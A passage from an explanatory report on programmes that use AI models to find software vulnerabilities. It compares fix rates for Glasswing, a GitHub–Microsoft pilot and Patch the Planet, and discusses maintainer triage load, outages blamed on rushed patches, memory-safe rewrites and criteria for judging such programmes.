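In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared these claims with Anthropic's data. VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes includes only entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while the dashboard's count of 629 includes every released fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in eight weeks, so many reports were recent, and the share fixed should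 rise if maintainers can keep up.

These figures exclude the vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Companies using a related scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for overworked volunteers to fix it.

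### Gold Eagle and the industry coalitions

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of flaws that AI has found. At launch, it was mainly a way to coordinate work and could not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration had not yet said which agency would run it day to day.

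CISA and the Treasury introduced Gold Eagle's software in August. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates, then opens cases in the system CISA already used to coordinate disclosures. Removing duplicates would help maintainers who receive the same finding from several researchers. The launch announcements describe what the software does but don't include the number of flaws repaired.

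Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. A critic in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) objected that coordination doesn't create engineers or maintenance windows for installing fixes.

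Industry has formed coalitions to supply some of that labour. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five that started between May and July:

- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat
- Athena, from the software company Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, from a Linux Foundation group for the financial sector
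- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from Nvidia

All five programmes aim to speed up repairs, partly with AI. When Poireault described them in September, the oldest was about four months old, and they had more plans than results. Their choice of targets may be a weakness. Lightwell, for example, concentrates on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use. Customers fund maintenance reliably, but this approach might never cover a library that matters mainly to small water utilities.

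### Fewer reports, with fixes attached

In a pilot, the code-hosting site GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). They sent these privately to the maintainers of six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All six already received money from a GitHub security fund.

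*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that an AI model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The researchers spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

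The security firm Trail of Bits runs a larger effort called Patch the Planet, which covers 70 codebases. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* reports 2,036 potential bugs. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were pending.

| Programme | Reports | Fixes accepted | Fixes released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 (56%) | 14 (14%) |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 (23%) | Not given |
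| Glasswing, open source | 5,087 | Not given | 629 (12%) |

Measured by released fixes alone, the pilot's figure is 14% and Glasswing's is 12%. The pilot's 56% uses a broader measure, so comparing it with Glasswing's 12% would overstate the benefit of careful checking. The pilot's task may also have been easier, because it dealt with six funded projects. Its results still suggest that maintainers will act on most reports if somebody else does the preparation.

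That preparation may be affordable. If all seven researchers worked for two full days on each of the six projects, they spent 84 person-days, or less than one person-day per report. At that rate, preparing Glasswing's 3,225 unchecked reports would take about 12 person-years. The Great Refactor's budget would cover that several times over, although sorting the raw findings takes further work.

### Where the reports pile up

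A newly found flaw remains a danger until somebody confirms it, repairs it, releases the repair and installs it. If any of these steps is already at capacity, finding flaws faster only lengthens the queue.

When someone reports a flaw in curl, confirming it takes most of the time, and the repair is usually quick. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how these reports have changed. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended its bug bounty early in 2026 because of invented reports, some describing functions that did not exist. Later reports are much better, but convincing reports take longer to assess. Each one takes hours or days and rarely comes with a fix.

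Many accurate reports also describe ordinary bugs that no attacker could use. VulnCheck examined 34 published reports that Anthropic's newer, opt-in scanning service had sent to curl. Curl's team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

OpenSSL's team told Poireault in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took six hours, the monthly work would rise from 54 hours to 420, or from a third of a full-time job to more than two and a half full-time jobs. Linux founder Linus Torvalds said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

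Netty's maintainer, by contrast, said in the GitHub pilot that repair was now the hard part. This fits with curl's experience, because people had already checked the reports sent to Netty, which left repair as the next bottleneck. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches, and serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch.

Scanning is now so cheap that organisations can start without considering the cost of dealing with the findings. Stenberg cites an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including fixes. Poireault reports that banks have told Chainguard they can now find flaws they aren't equipped to fix.

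Some money is going to the maintainers who handle bug reports. According to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and GitHub have pledged funds to OpenSSF and its sister project Alpha-Omega. If the money pays for maintainers' time, it may improve security more than another scanner would.

### Outages from hurried patches

Installing patches quickly has its own risks. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists the failures of one week in November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day, the US aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for longer than at any time since September 2001. Customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts on Monday, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down on Tuesday.

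The organisations that had outages gave separate explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release. None blamed hackers, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Officials and outside experts linked the outages to flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the NSA attributed failures to hurried repairs. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) adds that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Hurried patching probably caused some of these outages, but nobody has shown that it caused all of them.

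A surge in patches would be expected to cause more outages even if each patch were as safe as before. Suppose that every fix has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping an important system. The chance of at least one such failure in a month is then

60 fixes: 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 6%

1,200 fixes: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Real patches arrive in bundles, and their failures are not independent, so this shows only the direction of the effect. Less testing would make the effect worse. A programme that produces thousands of fixes must therefore also tell owners which few are urgent, so they can test the rest properly. "The systems that we built are not designed to cope with this volume," said Jen Ellis, who serves on the board of the CVE catalogue, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Two sandbox escapes, one coalition, and 622 patches*.

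### Repairing flaws or removing the class

Mass bug-fixing has the advantage of working on the software people already run. A repair usually changes a few lines, users get it in an ordinary update, and developers don't have to learn Rust. It also works on every kind of flaw, not only memory errors. Mythos Preview found an error in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let attackers forge certificates, for example to set up a convincing fake bank website. A faithful Rust translation would have kept that error. Attackers have used two of the flaws credited to Anthropic, and one of them, a database injection in the publishing system Ghost, was not a memory error either.

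The number of old bugs left to find may also shrink. Stenberg expects the surge in reports to slow eventually and says new findings tend to be less serious. If that continues, several hard years of triage could leave the most-used code in much better condition.

The case for removing a whole class of bugs is that the work doesn't have to start again each time a stronger model appears. Roughly two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, close to the 70% that Bradley and Sastry assume. Maintainers have to assess each error, repair it and release the fix, while a memory-safe rewrite would prevent nearly all of them, including those nobody has found. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years as its developers moved to memory-safe languages.

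Rust doesn't remove this class of flaw completely, because programmers can switch off some of its checks. The dashboard includes a flaw in Firecracker, a Rust program for running virtual machines, that let a guest make the host access memory out of bounds. A rewrite is also a far larger change than a patch, so both kinds of programme risk outages like those in November.

Much of the disagreement comes down to time. Suppose a library has 100 equally dangerous flaws, 70 of them memory errors. Bug-fixing removes 30 flaws after one year, and 80% of installations get the repairs. A rewrite removes all 70 memory errors, but it takes three years and reaches half of the installations. After T years (with T at least 3), the protection each has given, in flaws removed multiplied by years, is

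bug-fixing = 30 × 0.8 × (T − 1)

rewrite = 70 × 0.5 × (T − 3)

Bug-fixing is ahead by 96 to 70 over five years, but the rewrite is ahead by 245 to 216 over ten. If AI shortened the rewrite to one year, the rewrite would be ahead from the start. The model leaves out the bugs a rewrite may add and the new memory errors that programmers would keep writing in C without the rewrite.

The two approaches also work well together, because bug reports show where to remove a whole class of bugs. FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely, has 12 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard, ten of them for memory errors. Its maintainers should fix those flaws now. But a programme that finds ten memory errors in one project should offer to rewrite or formally verify the affected code before reporting more of them.

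### Judging a programme

Someone deciding whether to fund or join a programme can ask for the following:

1. **The selection rule and some rejected candidates.** A programme that can't say why it left something out probably chose by popularity or by what its sponsors use.
2. **Released fixes, with a date and a denominator.** Candidate counts show how much computing the programme bought. Installed fixes are better still, though few programmes measure them.
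3. **The share of reports that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities.** An outside firm's confirmation that a bug is real doesn't establish that an attacker could use it.
4. **What a maintainer receives.** A good report has a working demonstration, a proposed repair and a test, and somebody has already checked for duplicates.
5. **The money that reaches maintainers.** The Great Refactor sets aside $10 million of its $98 million detailed budget for grants to them. If an average library had 50,000 lines, that would be $5,000 for each of 2,000 libraries, spread over five years.
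6. **An agreed pace.** Projects should be able to limit the number of open reports, and the programme should say what it does when they reach the limit.
7. **A plan for after the funding ends.** Translated code needs maintainers who know Rust, and proofs need people who can repair them.
8. **A way for outsiders to check the results.** Glasswing's critics could challenge its record because Anthropic publishes a ledger. A programme that publishes only a headline total should get less credit for it.
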